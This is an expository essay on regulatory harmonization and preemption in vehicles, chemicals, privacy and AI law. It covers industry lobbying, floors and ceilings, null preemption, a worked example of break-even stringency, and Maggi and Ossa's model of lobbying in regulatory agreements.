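# Why industry asks for uniform rules and resists strict ones: the evidence from vehicles, chemicals, privacy and AI

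## Uniform rules, strict rules and preemption

Companies that sell the same product in several states or countries often face different rules in each place. Lawyers call this a patchwork, and they call replacing it with a common rule harmonization. Carmakers, chemical producers, companies that handle personal data and, more recently, developers of artificial intelligence have asked governments for harmonization. Many have also worked to keep the common rule lenient. Economists, political scientists and legal scholars study why firms want rules that are both uniform and lenient, and whether common rules adopted under this pressure end up weak.

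The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents General Motors, Toyota, Volkswagen, Ford and most other companies that sell cars in the United States, has asked for a uniform rule and objected to strict ones in the same statement. In its *Statement on Trump EV Executive Order*, its president, John Bozzella, described the electric-car sales requirements of California and the states that copy it as "by any measure not achievable". A few lines later he asked for "a single, national standard to reduce carbon in transportation".

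The association has opposed strict federal rules as well as state ones. *Comments on Reconsideration of 2009 Endangerment Finding and Greenhouse Gas Vehicle Standards* (Alliance for Automotive Innovation, 2025), a filing with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), called the federal limits for model years 2027 and later "simply not achievable" and asked for looser ones. After the EPA repealed those limits, carmakers asked a court not to bring them back (Guillén, 2026, *Automakers urge court not to reinstate Biden climate standards*). In November 2026, the association went to court to defend a Transportation Department rule that lowers the average fuel economy required by 2031 from 50.4 to 34.9 miles per gallon (Shepardson, 2026, *Automakers back Trump administration's rollback of US fuel economy rules*). The department estimates that the change saves manufacturers $1,289 per vehicle and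 costs drivers more than $1,600 in extra fuel over the vehicle's life.

The association told the court that carmakers need "certainty and stability in the standards", which is a reason to leave an existing rule alone but not a reason to prefer a standard of 34.9 to one of 50.4.

### Two separate wishes

A rule is uniform if it applies everywhere a firm sells, and its stringency is how much it requires of the firm. The fuel economy rule covered the whole country both before and after the change, but its stringency fell by nearly a third. There are real rules of all four kinds: uniform and strict, uniform and lenient, non-uniform and strict, and non-uniform and lenient.

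| | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| **Uniform** | Federal nutrition labels on packaged food | Federal labels on genetically modified food |
| **Varied** | State air-quality standards above the national minimum | Most state laws on AI passed in 2024 |

*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a history of how Congress has dealt with state rules on new technologies, describes two food cases. In the late 1980s many states were considering nutrition-label bills, and food manufacturers lobbied Congress to override them. Congress wrote tough rules and let the states enforce them but not change them. In 2014 Vermont passed a strict labeling law for genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed an act that barred state labels of this kind and required a far weaker federal one. Food companies asked for uniformity both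 times, but they had to accept a strict rule in the first case and got a weak one in the second, so asking for uniformity does not by itself determine how strict the federal rule will be.

The Center for Progressive Reform's *CPR Scholar Authors Discuss Their New Books on Federal Preemption* gives air quality as an example of a regime that is both varied and strict, where California and Connecticut have gone beyond the national standards. Fu and Phillips-Robins report that 41 states passed 107 AI laws in 2024. Most were narrow, and in sixteen states some of the laws only set up bodies to study the technology. Only Colorado put broad duties on developers.

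Stringency is easy to measure when a rule contains a number. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the EPA's 2021 rules required carmakers to improve greenhouse-gas performance by 10 percent in model year 2023, 5 percent in 2024, 6.6 percent in 2025 and 10 percent in 2026, while the industry had managed 2.5 percent a year over the previous decade. Privacy and AI laws are rarely so easy to compare. One may impose more duties and another heavier fines, and a strict law that nobody enforces may cost a firm less than a milder one that a regulator actively enforces. Ranking these laws by strictness therefore requires judgments that others could fairly dispute.

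### How a common rule comes about

In the United States, Congress can pass a statute, or a federal agency can write a rule under an existing one. The European Union can adopt a regulation, which binds people and firms in every member country without further national legislation. Governments can also sign an international agreement, such as the convention that sets common safety requirements for merchant ships.

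Firms can also produce a common rule without a common legislator. If one large market has a strict rule and making a separate version for other markets costs too much, a company may follow the strict rule everywhere. Several Republican supporters of a ban on state AI laws said they worried that California and New York would decide policy for the country in this way. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the worry justifies action by Congress only if the outlying state's rule is bad in substance and has a real prospect of becoming the national standard in practice. In their judgment, Colorado's rule arguably met the first condition, but no other state had followed it.

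When firms follow one state's rule by choice, every other state can still demand more the following year, but a federal statute can take away that freedom.

### Floors and ceilings

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. It rests on the clause of the US Constitution that makes federal law supreme. Glicksman and Levy (2007), in *A Collective Action Perspective on Ceiling Preemption By Federal Environmental Regulation*, set out the three forms that courts recognize. Congress may state in a statute that it overrides state law (express preemption). Congress may also regulate a subject so completely that it leaves the states no room (field preemption). Federal law also prevails when a state law conflicts with it (conflict preemption).

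Judges use these forms to recognize preemption, but which state rules it removes matters more to a firm. A floor is a common minimum that states may exceed but not go below, and a ceiling is a common maximum that they may not exceed. A federal law that takes over a field entirely is both. Glicksman and Levy point out that a floor follows almost automatically from a federal standard, since no company could excuse breaking that standard by pointing to a laxer state one. A ceiling needs further justification, because a stricter state law doesn't stop federal officials from enforcing the federal one.

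Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, argues against treating federal floors and ceilings as mirror images. Under a floor, many legislatures, agencies and courts can still act, and one of them may notice that the federal standard is out of date, whereas under a ceiling a single institution decides once. Buzbee calls this a "unitary federal choice" and thinks it can freeze regulation, because that institution may be poorly informed or influenced by the industry it regulates, and no other body can correct it. Buzbee also reports the reply from free-market advocates, who want a single decision because manufacturers can then plan without many uncoordinated regulators changing the terms.

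A floor does little for a company that wants one rule, because states can still add different requirements on top of it. Only a ceiling, or a floor that no state chooses to exceed, delivers uniformity, so a request for one national standard is nearly always a request for a ceiling. Buzbee's *Preemption Hard Look Review, Regulatory Interaction, and the Quest for Stewardship* goes further and describes industry pleas for preemption as inherently antiregulatory. That seems too strong as a general claim, since the nutrition-label law was a tough law and a ceiling, and industry asked for it. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress is most likely to regulate when supporters of regulation can strike a deal with an industry that fears multiplying state requirements more than any single federal rule. In such a deal, supporters accept a ceiling in exchange for a strict standard. Some arrangements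 are mixed. In the best known, federal law bars states from setting car emission standards but lets California seek a waiver.

### Null preemption

A federal ceiling on state regulation normally comes with a federal rule. In *Null Preemption*, Nash (2010) calls it null preemption when the federal government chooses not to regulate and also forbids the states to fill the gap.

Nash's main example is greenhouse gas from car exhausts in the 2000s. The EPA argued in court that it had no power to regulate these emissions. After the Supreme Court rejected the argument in 2007, the agency refused to let the states regulate the emissions, and two years later it still had no rule of its own. Nash accepts that having no regulation may sometimes be the right policy, but objects to the federal government making that choice for the states. When the federal government declines to act, it is usually because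 it weighs costs or risks differently from the states, and Nash does not think such a disagreement entitles it to stop them from protecting their own residents. Nash makes an exception only where federal regulation would cost more than it is worth and state regulation would do substantial harm to other states. Nash is also more suspicious when an agency, rather than Congress, both declines to regulate and blocks the states from doing so.

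According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, Congress has typically replaced the state laws it removed with a substantive federal rule, and the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private conduct there. The airline law of 1978 comes fairly close to that limit, since it cut back federal control and also forbade states to regulate rates, routes or services. It also fits Nash's exception rather well, because a state that fixed air fares would be fixing them for travelers from elsewhere too. The proposed ban on enforcing most state AI laws, which the Senate defeated in July 2025, would not have replaced those laws with federal rules.

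EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) repealed every federal greenhouse-gas standard for vehicles on the ground that the Clean Air Act gives the agency no power to set them. *EPA endangerment repeal could expose industry to legal blowback* (Chemnick and Clark, 2026) reported that the agency still reads the act as barring states from setting their own standards, "whether EPA has issued standards for particular emissions or not". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation had argued some months earlier that the clause restricting states refers to "emissions" without limit, while EPA may regulate only pollutants it finds dangerous, so the act can bar states from regulating emissions that EPA itself cannot regulate. Ann Carlson, a law professor at UCLA, told Chemnick and Clark that the states would have the stronger argument. Amorie Hummel, an attorney in private practice,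 thought that preemption probably survives the repeal but that EPA has weakened its own case.

The association urged the EPA to write looser standards as a backstop rather than have none, partly because it expected the next administration to reverse the policy. The fuel economy rule of 34.9 miles per gallon also remains, under a different statute with its own bar on state law. A car's carbon dioxide emissions depend closely on how much fuel it burns, so for that gas one can reasonably describe the outcome as either null preemption or a lenient ceiling.

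### The European terms

European lawyers make nearly the same distinction under other names. Minimum harmonization sets a floor, and member countries may go further. Maximum harmonization sets both a floor and a ceiling, so countries must set aside conflicting national rules and admit any product that complies. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the EU's highest court does not allow a general minimum standard under the treaty article that most single-market laws rely on. Tobacco companies used this to argue that an EU directive on tobacco products was an unlawful minimum standard, hoping to block national measures such as plain packaging. They lost because the court read the directive as covering only certain aspects of the packet.

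Something like null preemption can happen in Europe too. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noticed that the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act placed most of its duties on "high-risk" systems but was written to harmonize the rules for all AI systems. A country that wanted to limit the carbon footprint of ordinary AI products, for example, would have needed the Commission's approval under a narrow exception, even though the draft itself set no requirement on the subject. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 differs from that draft.

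### Weak compared with what?

Whether a common rule is weak depends on what it is compared with. At least three comparisons are in use: the strictest rule that any state or country already has, the average of existing rules weighted by the number of people who live under each, and what would have happened without a common rule.

The federal labeling law for genetically modified food can look weak or strong depending on whether it is compared with the strictest state rule or the average one. When it passed, Vermont, with about 0.2 percent of the American population, was the only state with a labeling requirement in force. Suppose Vermont's label scores 100, no label scores 0, and the federal label scores 20, an invented figure for which any low number would do. The federal law is then much weaker than Vermont's rule but much stronger than the population-weighted average of state rules, which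 is only 0.2.

The most important comparison for deciding whether harmonization weakens rules is with no federal law at all, but it requires guessing what would have happened. Connecticut and Maine had passed labeling laws that would take effect once enough other states joined them, and about half the states had bills or ballot measures pending. If states with half the population had copied Vermont, the average would have reached 50 and the federal label would again look weak. If those proposals had failed, the federal label would look strong, unless food companies had printed Vermont's label on packets nationwide to avoid making two versions, so that nearly everyone saw the strict one.

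None of the three yardsticks measures whether a rule is good, so a rule can be weak by all three and still be the better policy. Fu and Phillips-Robins note a broad expert consensus that genetically modified foods posed no additional risk, and many people thought that prominent labels would confuse shoppers.

### Four kinds of evidence

Economic theory can show when a firm would gain from a stricter common rule, given its costs and its rivals' costs, but not how often real firms are in that position. Lobbying records show what companies asked for and from whom, though a company may publicly request something it never expects to get, and a request does not prove influence. Statistical comparisons of many countries or states can detect whether standards rose or fell together, but they depend on someone's scoring of stringency and have trouble separating the effect of a common rule from whatever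 led governments to adopt it. Case histories trace the bargaining step by step and can show a firm changing its mind, but there are few of them, and scholars tend to choose disputes dramatic enough to leave a record.

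## Why a firm may accept a stricter rule to get a single one

A company can save money under a national rule that is stricter than what most states require. The example below uses invented figures to show when this happens.

### A worked example

Suppose a manufacturer sells a million units of the same product each year in each of ten states. Four states have a rule that adds $100 to the cost of a unit, and the other six have no rule. The firm can make a compliant version for the four and a plain one for the six, but designing, certifying and stocking a second version costs $150 million a year regardless of sales. This fixed cost of an additional version is called the version cost.

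Under the patchwork, the firm makes both versions because that costs less than building every unit to the strict rule. Complying in the four strict states costs $400 million and the second version adds $150 million, for a total of $550 million. Building all ten million units to the strict rule would cost $100 each, or $1 billion.

Now suppose Congress considers a single rule for all ten states, which no state may exceed. A rule costing $55 a unit would cost the firm $550 million a year, the same as it pays now. The firm would prefer any single rule costing less than that to the existing patchwork, so $55 a unit is its break-even stringency. A national rule costing $50 a unit would extend regulation to six states that had none and still save the firm $50 million a year.

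Let *p* be the share of sales in strict states, *c* the cost per unit of their rule, *F* the version cost and *N* the total number of units. Break-even stringency is then the smaller of *pc* + *F*/*N* and *c*. The term *pc* is the sales-weighted average cost of the state rules, here $40, and *F*/*N* is the saving per unit from making one version instead of two, here $15.

| Strict states | Version cost | Cost of making two versions | Cost of building everything to the strict rule | Break-even stringency per unit |
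|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $150 million | $550 million | $1,000 million | $55 |
| 4 | None | $400 million | $1,000 million | $40 |
| 8 | $150 million | $950 million | $1,000 million | $95 |
| 4 | $700 million | $1,100 million | $1,000 million | $100 |
| 1 | $150 million | $250 million | $1,000 million | $25 |
| 9 | $150 million | $1,050 million | $1,000 million | $100 |

With no version cost, the firm gains nothing from uniformity and will accept only a national rule that is no stricter than the average state's. With a version cost of $700 million, a plain version is not worth making, so the firm builds everything to the strict rule and four states in effect regulate all ten. Political scientists call the spread of strict rules from a large market the California effect. A firm in this position already makes a single version, so a federal ceiling could help it only by being more lenient,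 and any complaint it makes about the patchwork is really an objection to the strict rule.

### What raises and lowers the limit

Each new state law raises break-even stringency, usually by $10 in the example. The first raises it by $25, because the firm then also needs a second version. The ninth raises it by only $5, because the firm then stops making the plain version. Supporters of regulation who cannot get a bill through Congress can therefore raise the stringency companies will accept there by winning in one more state.

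The calculation depends on the federal rule being a ceiling. If Congress set a floor costing $50 a unit and the four strict states kept their $100 rule, the firm would pay $400 million in those states, $300 million in the other six and $150 million for the second version. The total would be $850 million, $300 million more than before. Any floor that raises costs in the six unregulated states leaves this firm worse off, so a company that would accept a $50 ceiling has good reason to oppose a $10 floor.

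Break-even stringency cannot exceed the strictest state's level if a product built to that state's rule is legal everywhere, because the firm can always build everything that way. But some rules conflict, as when two states require different wording in the same place on a label. If five states had mutually incompatible rules, each costing $100 a unit, the firm would need five extra versions. The patchwork would then cost $1.25 billion, and the firm would accept a national rule costing up to $125 a unit.

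Expecting stricter state laws can also raise the firm's limit above the cost of any rule now in force. Suppose the firm is certain that eight states will soon have a rule costing $150 a unit. The patchwork would then cost $1.35 billion, so the firm would accept a national rule costing up to $135 a unit, although no state rule now costs more than $100. If the firm thinks this change is as likely as no change, its limit is $95.

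The hope of winning in court lowers the limit in the same way. If the firm sees an even chance that a court will strike down the four state rules, and the lawsuit costs little, its expected cost under the patchwork falls to $275 million and its limit to $27.50. In *Against Preemption*, Hills (2007) argues that courts should not readily infer preemption and that federalism can improve the national legislative process. The example suggests one way it could, because a company that can't get rid of state laws in court has to go to Congress and offer something in return.

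### Accepting a rule and preferring it

The firm would accept a national rule costing up to $55, but it would prefer a laxer one. A national rule costing $20 would save it $350 million a year, and null preemption would save it the full $550 million. A company that endorses a federal standard may therefore be settling for its second or third choice because it does not expect null preemption.

In the example, supporters of regulation who care about the average level of protection across the country lose from any national ceiling below $40. Both sides gain only from a rule between $40 and $55, and their bargaining power determines where in that range they settle. The range is $15 wide, equal to the version cost per unit. With no version cost, the range disappears, because every dollar the firm saves then comes from weaker regulation.

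The Center for Progressive Reform's *Cooperative Federalism and Climate Change* points out that industry almost always complains of a patchwork when state rules are tougher than federal ones, and infers that its real aim is to weaken regulation. But the pattern doesn't establish that aim, because a firm that cared only about the cost of making a second version would also complain only about tougher states. Where a state's rule is laxer, the firm can sell the federal version. The center is right, though, that companies can present savings from a laxer rule as savings from uniformity. Of the $350 million that a $20 rule would save, $150 million comes from dropping the second version and $200 million from the lower standard.

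The example also assumes that the firm stays in every state. If it earned only $120 on each plain unit, leaving the four strict states would cost it $480 million. That is less than the $550 million it pays to stay, so it would leave, and its limit would fall to $48. The example leaves out competitors too, and a large firm sometimes gains from a costly rule because smaller rivals find the cost harder to bear.

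### Defensive preemption

In 1985 E. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian argued in *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* that inconsistent state rules can lead an industry to lobby for uniform federal regulation. Their evidence, according to DeShazo and Freeman's *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation* (2007), was the first significant federal air pollution laws, including the vehicle laws of 1965 and 1967. Carmakers and producers of soft coal faced state laws that were becoming stricter and more varied, and asked for federal standards that would override them. This is defensive preemption, in which an industry seeks a federal rule because states have begun to regulate it.

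DeShazo and Freeman explained why environmentalists and state officials join industry in seeking federal rules. Scholars usually give two reasons why these groups want federal minimum standards. States may weaken their rules to attract industry (a race to the bottom), and pollution crosses state borders. DeShazo and Freeman thought neither reason applied in the usual way to climate change, but that state action still led environmentalists to turn to Congress because it left them unsatisfied. A state that cuts its emissions bears the cost while the whole world shares the benefit, so its government and its regulated companies want other states to share the burden.

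State laws thus push both camps toward federal legislation at the same time, for different reasons. DeShazo and Freeman called this hitting the "regulatory sweet spot", and they thought state laws would bring federal action sooner.

They also tried to explain which kind of law the two camps would agree on. Under emissions trading, or cap-and-trade, the government limits total emissions, issues allowances that add up to the limit, and lets companies buy and sell them. Environmentalists often worry that trading will leave some neighborhoods with dirtier air, but carbon dioxide does harm by accumulating in the atmosphere, wherever it comes from. Companies liked the lower cost and the chance to lobby for free allowances and credits.

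### The 2007 forecast

DeShazo and Freeman, who said they were not building a formal predictive model, predicted that US climate legislation was "likely to soon contain a cap-and-trade regime". Many others expected the same. Tomkins, Stone and Onken (2009), in *Litigating Global Warming*, a guide to the lawsuits that trading programs might bring, treated such regulation as apparently inevitable. *Policymaking Under Pressure*, an article by Coglianese and D'Ambrosio, was more skeptical and disputed the hope that piecemeal state policies would form the basis for a comprehensive one.

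Buzbee's *State Greenhouse Gas Regulation, Federal Climate Change Legislation, and the Preemption Sword* reported a broad consensus that state environmental rules turn industries that once opposed federal law into supporters of it. Legal Planet's *Should State Cap and Trade Programs Be Preempted?* (2009) counted 29 states with renewable electricity requirements and greenhouse-gas caps covering more than half the states. Fifteen states were set to follow California's rules for cars.

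In June 2009 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 212 to pass the American Clean Energy and Security Act, which included a national cap-and-trade program. The bill did not pass the Senate, and Congress has not enacted an economy-wide cap since.

DeShazo and Freeman were right about the form of the bill but wrong that it would soon become law. The bargaining over allowances also went much as they expected. Buzbee describes how the bill's sponsors dropped a plan to auction allowances in the spring of 2009 and gave many of them free to powerful interests. In the worked example, free allowances worth $20 a unit to the firm would act as a subsidy, so the firm would accept a rule costing $75 instead of $55. Buzbee notes that free allocation need not change total emissions over the long run if the cap stays the same, but critics of the House bill thought the cap was too high and fell too slowly.

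### What the theory leaves out

The theory explains why people ask Congress for a law, but not whether Congress passes one. Freeman and Spence (2014) later argued in *Old Statutes, New Problems* that ideological polarization had made legislation harder to pass and left federal agencies to adapt old statutes to new problems. In *The Environmental Protection Agency's Role in U.S. Climate Policy*, Freeman (2020) recounts how the EPA did this with greenhouse gases, regulating them under the Clean Air Act only after the Supreme Court had confirmed its authority and President Obama had fully backed the effort.

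Industry can also seek relief from state rules outside Congress. Carmakers sued to block California's 2004 carbon standards. Legal Planet's *The Car Industry's Rollback Effort* (2017) cites a *New York Times* report that the EPA's 2007 refusal to let the state enforce them was part of a bargain in which the industry supported an energy bill. While companies had a real chance of removing state rules without a new statute, they had less reason to accept a strict one. A month before the House voted on the climate bill, Obama announced a national standard for cars, and the carmakers agreed not to contest it. The industry with perhaps the most to gain from a single rule therefore already had one when the House voted.

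The case for uniform rules was always weaker for power plants. Cars cross state lines and must meet product standards, which govern what may be sold in a place. Power plants must meet process standards, which govern how firms make things in a place, and a plant that meets its own state's standard never needs a second version for the state next door. Glicksman and Levy therefore find that concerns about uniformity matter less for stationary sources of pollution and give little support to a broad federal ceiling. Yet DeShazo and Freeman expected climate regulation to burden transport and electric power most. Because its version cost is close to zero, a power company has no reason to accept a national rule stricter than the average of the rules it already faces, which is zero if all its plants are in states without rules.

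The theory also treats industry as a single interest, although companies were divided over the 2009 bill, partly by where they operated and what fuel they used. Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, bases his explanation on such regional differences. In his account, the Clean Air Act of 1970 passed because heavily industrialized states were already moving to control pollution and gained by imposing minimum standards on less developed states that competed with them for factories. Industry and labor in the polluted states supported the law along with environmentalists. Minimum standards raise the costs of these firms' competitors, so the firms have a reason to want federal law even when they save no money by making fewer versions of a product.

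Johnston argues that climate legislation had no majority of this kind. In 2002 coal supplied well over 95 percent of the electricity generated in Wyoming and West Virginia and more than half in another eighteen states. It supplied less than a quarter in only nine states. He concludes that most states would have lost from a price on carbon, and that party loyalties reinforced the division because Republicans in Congress came mainly from the South and Midwest, where the losses would be largest. The argument is plausible, but Johnston made it after the bill had failed. His figures also leave 21 states between a quarter and a half, so his claim that most states would have lost depends on how many of those he counts as losers.

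Johnston's account suggests another problem with defensive preemption. A firm weighs each state by its sales there, so a strict rule in California matters far more to it than one in Wyoming. But the two states have equal votes in the Senate. A few populous states can therefore create an expensive patchwork of rules without winning many senators over to federal legislation.

Public demand also matters. *Rational Choice Versus Republican Moment* (Schroeder, 1998) examines the environmental laws of 1969 to 1973, which imposed large costs on industry. Many scholars thought self-interest could not explain these laws, because millions of people who each gain a little from clean air have little reason to organize, while a few companies with a lot to lose have strong reason to. They credited a period of broad public mobilization instead. Schroeder replies that environmental groups can get people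 to organize by offering members private benefits, but he concedes that this does not explain why industry failed to stop the laws. Defensive preemption may explain part of that failure, at least for carmakers, who had something to gain from a federal rule.

Public pressure was harder to build in 2009 than in 1970. As Buzbee wrote that summer, the threat of climate change was largely invisible and would become most evident decades later, and lawmakers did not want to add to costs during a recession. People living with smog in 1970 could expect to see a law's benefits, but Johnston points out that a carbon cap promised no noticeable climate benefit in the short term.

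Industry and environmentalists both wanted federal climate action, but industry wanted it to limit how strict state rules could be, while environmentalists wanted states to remain free to go further. They would therefore not necessarily support the same bill. Center for Progressive Reform scholars report that Representatives John Dingell and Rick Boucher presented preemption as politically necessary to pass a climate bill. According to Legal Planet, most environmentalists opposed federal preemption of state climate policy.

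Adler (2026), in a brief to the Supreme Court, argues that preemption is rare under federal environmental law and that Congress meant federal law to supplement state pollution control. If so, defensive preemption probably explains only a limited group of statutes, mainly those covering products sold across state lines.

Some of the conditions of 2007 have returned. After the EPA repealed its greenhouse-gas rules for vehicles, Holland & Hart's *EPA's Retreat on GHGs Reshapes Preemption Debate* warned that a similar retreat on power plants and factories could lead states to adopt their own standards, producing a national patchwork. Marten Law's *State and Local Climate Laws Draw Federal Scrutiny* counts at least twenty states with climate or environmental justice laws that might draw a federal challenge. It also describes a 2025 executive order that told the attorney general to identify executive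 and legislative actions against such laws. By the arithmetic above, companies will accept a stricter rule from Congress when there are more state laws, but a less strict one when there is a good chance that the federal government will remove those laws without companies having to concede anything.

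## Formal models of how strict a shared rule turns out to be

Governments may settle on a common rule anywhere below a firm's break-even stringency, and economists and political scientists have built models to predict how strict it will be. Two older predictions are opposites.

### The race to the bottom and the California effect

In a race to the bottom, governments compete for factories by relaxing their rules. Suppose two neighboring states both limit factory smoke strictly. If one relaxes its limit, its plants can undercut those next door, and some production moves there. The other state then relaxes its own limit to win the production back. Both end up with dirtier air and the same factories. Each would have preferred that both stay strict, but neither could bring that about alone.

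Competition for industry can lead states to relax their rules only if the cost of a rule depends on where a firm produces, as it does with a process standard. A product standard gives a firm no reason to move, since a car sold in California must meet California's limits wherever the factory is. The saving from moving must also be large enough to matter compared with wages and transport, and governments must want the industry enough to accept its pollution. A government that counted all the harm to its residents would stop relaxing its rules once the harm outweighed the extra production, so competition between states doesn't by itself make rules too weak.

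The political scientist David Vogel called the opposite prediction the "California effect." *Trading up* (Vogel, 1995) describes two ways that product standards can rise toward the level of a large, strict market. In the first, a firm that finds a second version too expensive, like the manufacturer with a $700 million version cost in the earlier example, builds everything to the strict rule, and no other government has to act. The second way is political. A firm that already meets the strict rule for its exports has paid for the design and the equipment. If its home country adopts the rule, its costs barely change, while rivals that sell only at home have to catch up. The exporter therefore has a reason to support the strict rule, or at least to stop opposing it.

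For either effect to occur, the strict market must be large enough that firms would rather comply than leave, and its officials must be able to keep out products that don't comply. Products that meet the strict rule must also be legal elsewhere. The political effect further requires that only some firms in the laxer country export to the strict market. If none exported to California, all would have reason to oppose its rule at home, and if all did, none would gain an advantage over the others. Researchers have since tested the effect with data on many countries' standards.

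Together, the two predictions suggest that governments need agreements to keep factory rules strict, while product rules can stay strict without them. A more recent model supports the claim about factory rules and gives a reason to worry about agreements on products.

### Maggi and Ossa's model

In *The Political Economy of International Regulatory Cooperation* (2023), the trade economists Giovanni Maggi and Ralph Ossa modeled governments that negotiate rules under pressure from producers. They wanted to examine the public complaint that corporations use trade agreements to weaken safety and environmental rules.

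Their world consists of many small countries that have already abolished tariffs. In each country some people own things specialized to one industry, such as car plants, and earn profits from them. These producers lobby. Consumers do not, because they are too many and too scattered to organize. Each government chooses its rules to maximize

(1 + *γ*) × producers' profits + consumers' gains − pollution damage.

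The weight *γ* (gamma) is the extra weight that lobbying gives to profits. If it is zero, the government maximizes the country's welfare, and if it is 1, the government counts each dollar of profit as two. Maggi and Ossa judge the result with *γ* set to zero. Most earlier models of trade negotiations used the same formula to predict and to judge what governments would do, so they could not show how an agreement might please governments but harm the public.

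A product standard in this model caps the pollution from each unit sold in a country. Cleaner versions cost more to make, and buyers see no difference between them. Producers can sell anywhere in the world for the same price after compliance costs, so when one small country tightens its rule, its consumers pay the whole cost. Local producers neither gain nor lose, and lobbying has no effect on the rule. But if many countries loosen their rules together, the product becomes cheaper, people buy more of it, and the price that producers receive rises everywhere. All producers gain, so in a negotiation producers in every country lobby for looser rules, which Maggi and Ossa call co-lobbying.

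A process standard caps the pollution from factories in a country. Consumers can buy from anywhere at the world price, so the cost of a small country's strict rule falls on its own producers, who lobby against it. The same producers would like strict rules abroad, because those raise foreign rivals' costs and push up the world price. When governments negotiate, each country's producers lobby for lenient rules at home and strict rules abroad, and their demands partly cancel out, which is called countervailing lobbying.

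### A two-country example

Suppose there are only two countries, A and B, which are identical, and each can have a strict rule or a lax one. Both governments count a dollar of profit as two dollars. The figures are invented, in millions of dollars a year, and show what happens if A makes its rule lax.

| | Product standard | Process standard |
|---|---|---|
| Profits of A's producers | +30 | +60 |
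| Profits of B's producers | +30 | −40 |
| Net effect on A's residents | −80 | −80 |
| A's government, deciding alone | 2 × 30 − 80 = −20 | 2 × 60 − 80 = +40 |
| Both governments, deciding together | 2 × 60 − 80 = +40 | 2 × 20 − 80 = −40 |
| True total for both countries | −20 | −60 |

With the product standard, A's government keeps its rule strict when it decides alone, because half the extra profit from loosening it would go to B's producers. B's government does the same. When they negotiate, they count the profits of both groups and agree to loosen both rules. Each lax rule does $20 million more harm than good, so the agreement leaves the two countries $40 million worse off in total.

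With the process standard, each government acting alone chooses the lax rule, which raises its own producers' profits partly at the expense of the other country's producers. When the two governments decide together and count those losses too, the gain in profits shrinks from $60 million to $20 million. Even counted double, that is less than the harm, so they agree on the strict rule, and the two countries together gain $120 million.

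A looser product standard can be better. Suppose loosening the rule in A cost A's residents only $50 million and the governments gave profits no extra weight. A's government would still refuse to loosen the rule alone, because its producers would gain only $30 million. But producers in the two countries together would gain $60 million, so an agreement to loosen both rules would be an improvement.

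### How strong the lobbies have to be

Real rules have more than two settings. In *Are Trade Agreements Good For You?* (Maggi and Ossa, 2020), an earlier version of the model, governments choose how much pollution to allow per unit, and the solution takes the form of equations. If all countries are identical and every number other than *γ* equals 1, the equations become short. Writing *x* for the pollution allowed per unit:

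- Governments acting alone set product standards where *x*² + *x* = 1.
- Governments acting alone set process standards where *x*² + *x* = 1 + *γ*.
- An agreement on either kind sets *x*² + *x*/2 = 1 + *γ*/2.

The best rule for the public allows 0.78 units of pollution, which is what governments would agree to if *γ* were zero. The table gives the pollution allowed in each case and, in brackets, welfare as a percentage of the best possible.

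| Extra weight on profits (*γ*) | Product standard, acting alone | Process standard, acting alone | Agreement on either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 (96) | 0.62 (96) | 0.78 (100) |
| 1 | 0.62 (96) | 1.00 (94) | 1.00 (94) |
| 4 | 0.62 (96) | 1.79 (25) | 1.50 (56) |

Because the countries are identical, an agreement produces the same rule whether it covers products or processes, but the rules they would set without an agreement are different for products than for processes. When *γ* is 4, a negotiated rule that achieves 56 percent of the best possible welfare is much worse than separate product rules, which would achieve 96 percent, but much better than separate process rules, which would achieve 25 percent.

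In the top row, governments free of lobbying set both kinds of rule slightly too strictly when they act alone. If some countries relax a product standard, the world price rises and people elsewhere buy less of the polluting product, but no government counts that benefit to foreigners. Similarly, a strict process standard pushes some production, and its pollution, into other countries. A little lobbying can therefore improve process standards. At a *γ* of about 0.4, governments acting alone happen to choose the best rule, and an agreement can only make the outcome worse.

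Maggi and Ossa's general results follow the same pattern. An agreement loosens product standards, which raises welfare if lobbies are weak and lowers it if they are strong. An agreement loosens process standards if lobbies are weak and tightens them if they are strong. Welfare rises in both cases but may fall if lobbies are of intermediate strength. The argument for loosening product standards disappears if governments can tax consumption as well as regulate it. They would then choose the best policies without an agreement, and an agreement would be harmful whenever lobbying had any influence.

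The online appendix to *The Political Economy of International Regulatory Cooperation* extends the results to a limited number of countries, each large enough to affect world prices. Some of the results then hold only if the countries are fairly similar. For process standards, strong lobbies lead to a tighter and better agreement only if their strength does not differ too much between countries.

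### Which industries the model fits

Of the four industries whose firms have asked for uniform rules, the car industry best fits the case of product standards, since Maggi and Ossa use emission limits on cars sold in a country as their example. Chemical companies face both product and process standards, because one set of laws determines which substances they may sell and another limits what their plants may release.

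Privacy and AI laws are harder to classify. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, and its AI Act covers systems sold there wherever the developer is based. Both laws resemble product standards in that a company cannot escape them by moving. But many of their requirements concern how a company handles data or how it trains and tests a model, which it may do once for all its customers. Maggi and Ossa set aside such mixed rules, which include bans on selling goods made with child labor. Their prediction that agreements loosen product standards therefore applies to privacy and AI laws only by analogy.

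Even for cars, the model does not fit greenhouse gases well. Maggi and Ossa assume that pollution harms only the country where people use the product, which is roughly true of smog. Carbon dioxide harms other countries too, so a government acting alone has reason to set too lax a limit, and an agreement could tighten it.

The most important assumption is that producers in an industry are alike. Maggi and Ossa assume perfect competition, where they write that there is "no meaningful notion of firms", so every car producer gains from a looser emission limit. The political half of the California effect instead depends on some firms gaining when a strict rule burdens their rivals. Suppose that A's producers in the two-country example already meet the strict rule for exports to a third country, and that a lax rule would cost them $10 million in lost advantage over B's producers, who would still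 gain $30 million. The governments together would value the lax rule at 2 × 20 − 80 = −40 and keep A's rule strict, so one group of producers with a different interest is enough to reverse the result. Other economists have modeled large firms that want stricter rules for a similar reason.

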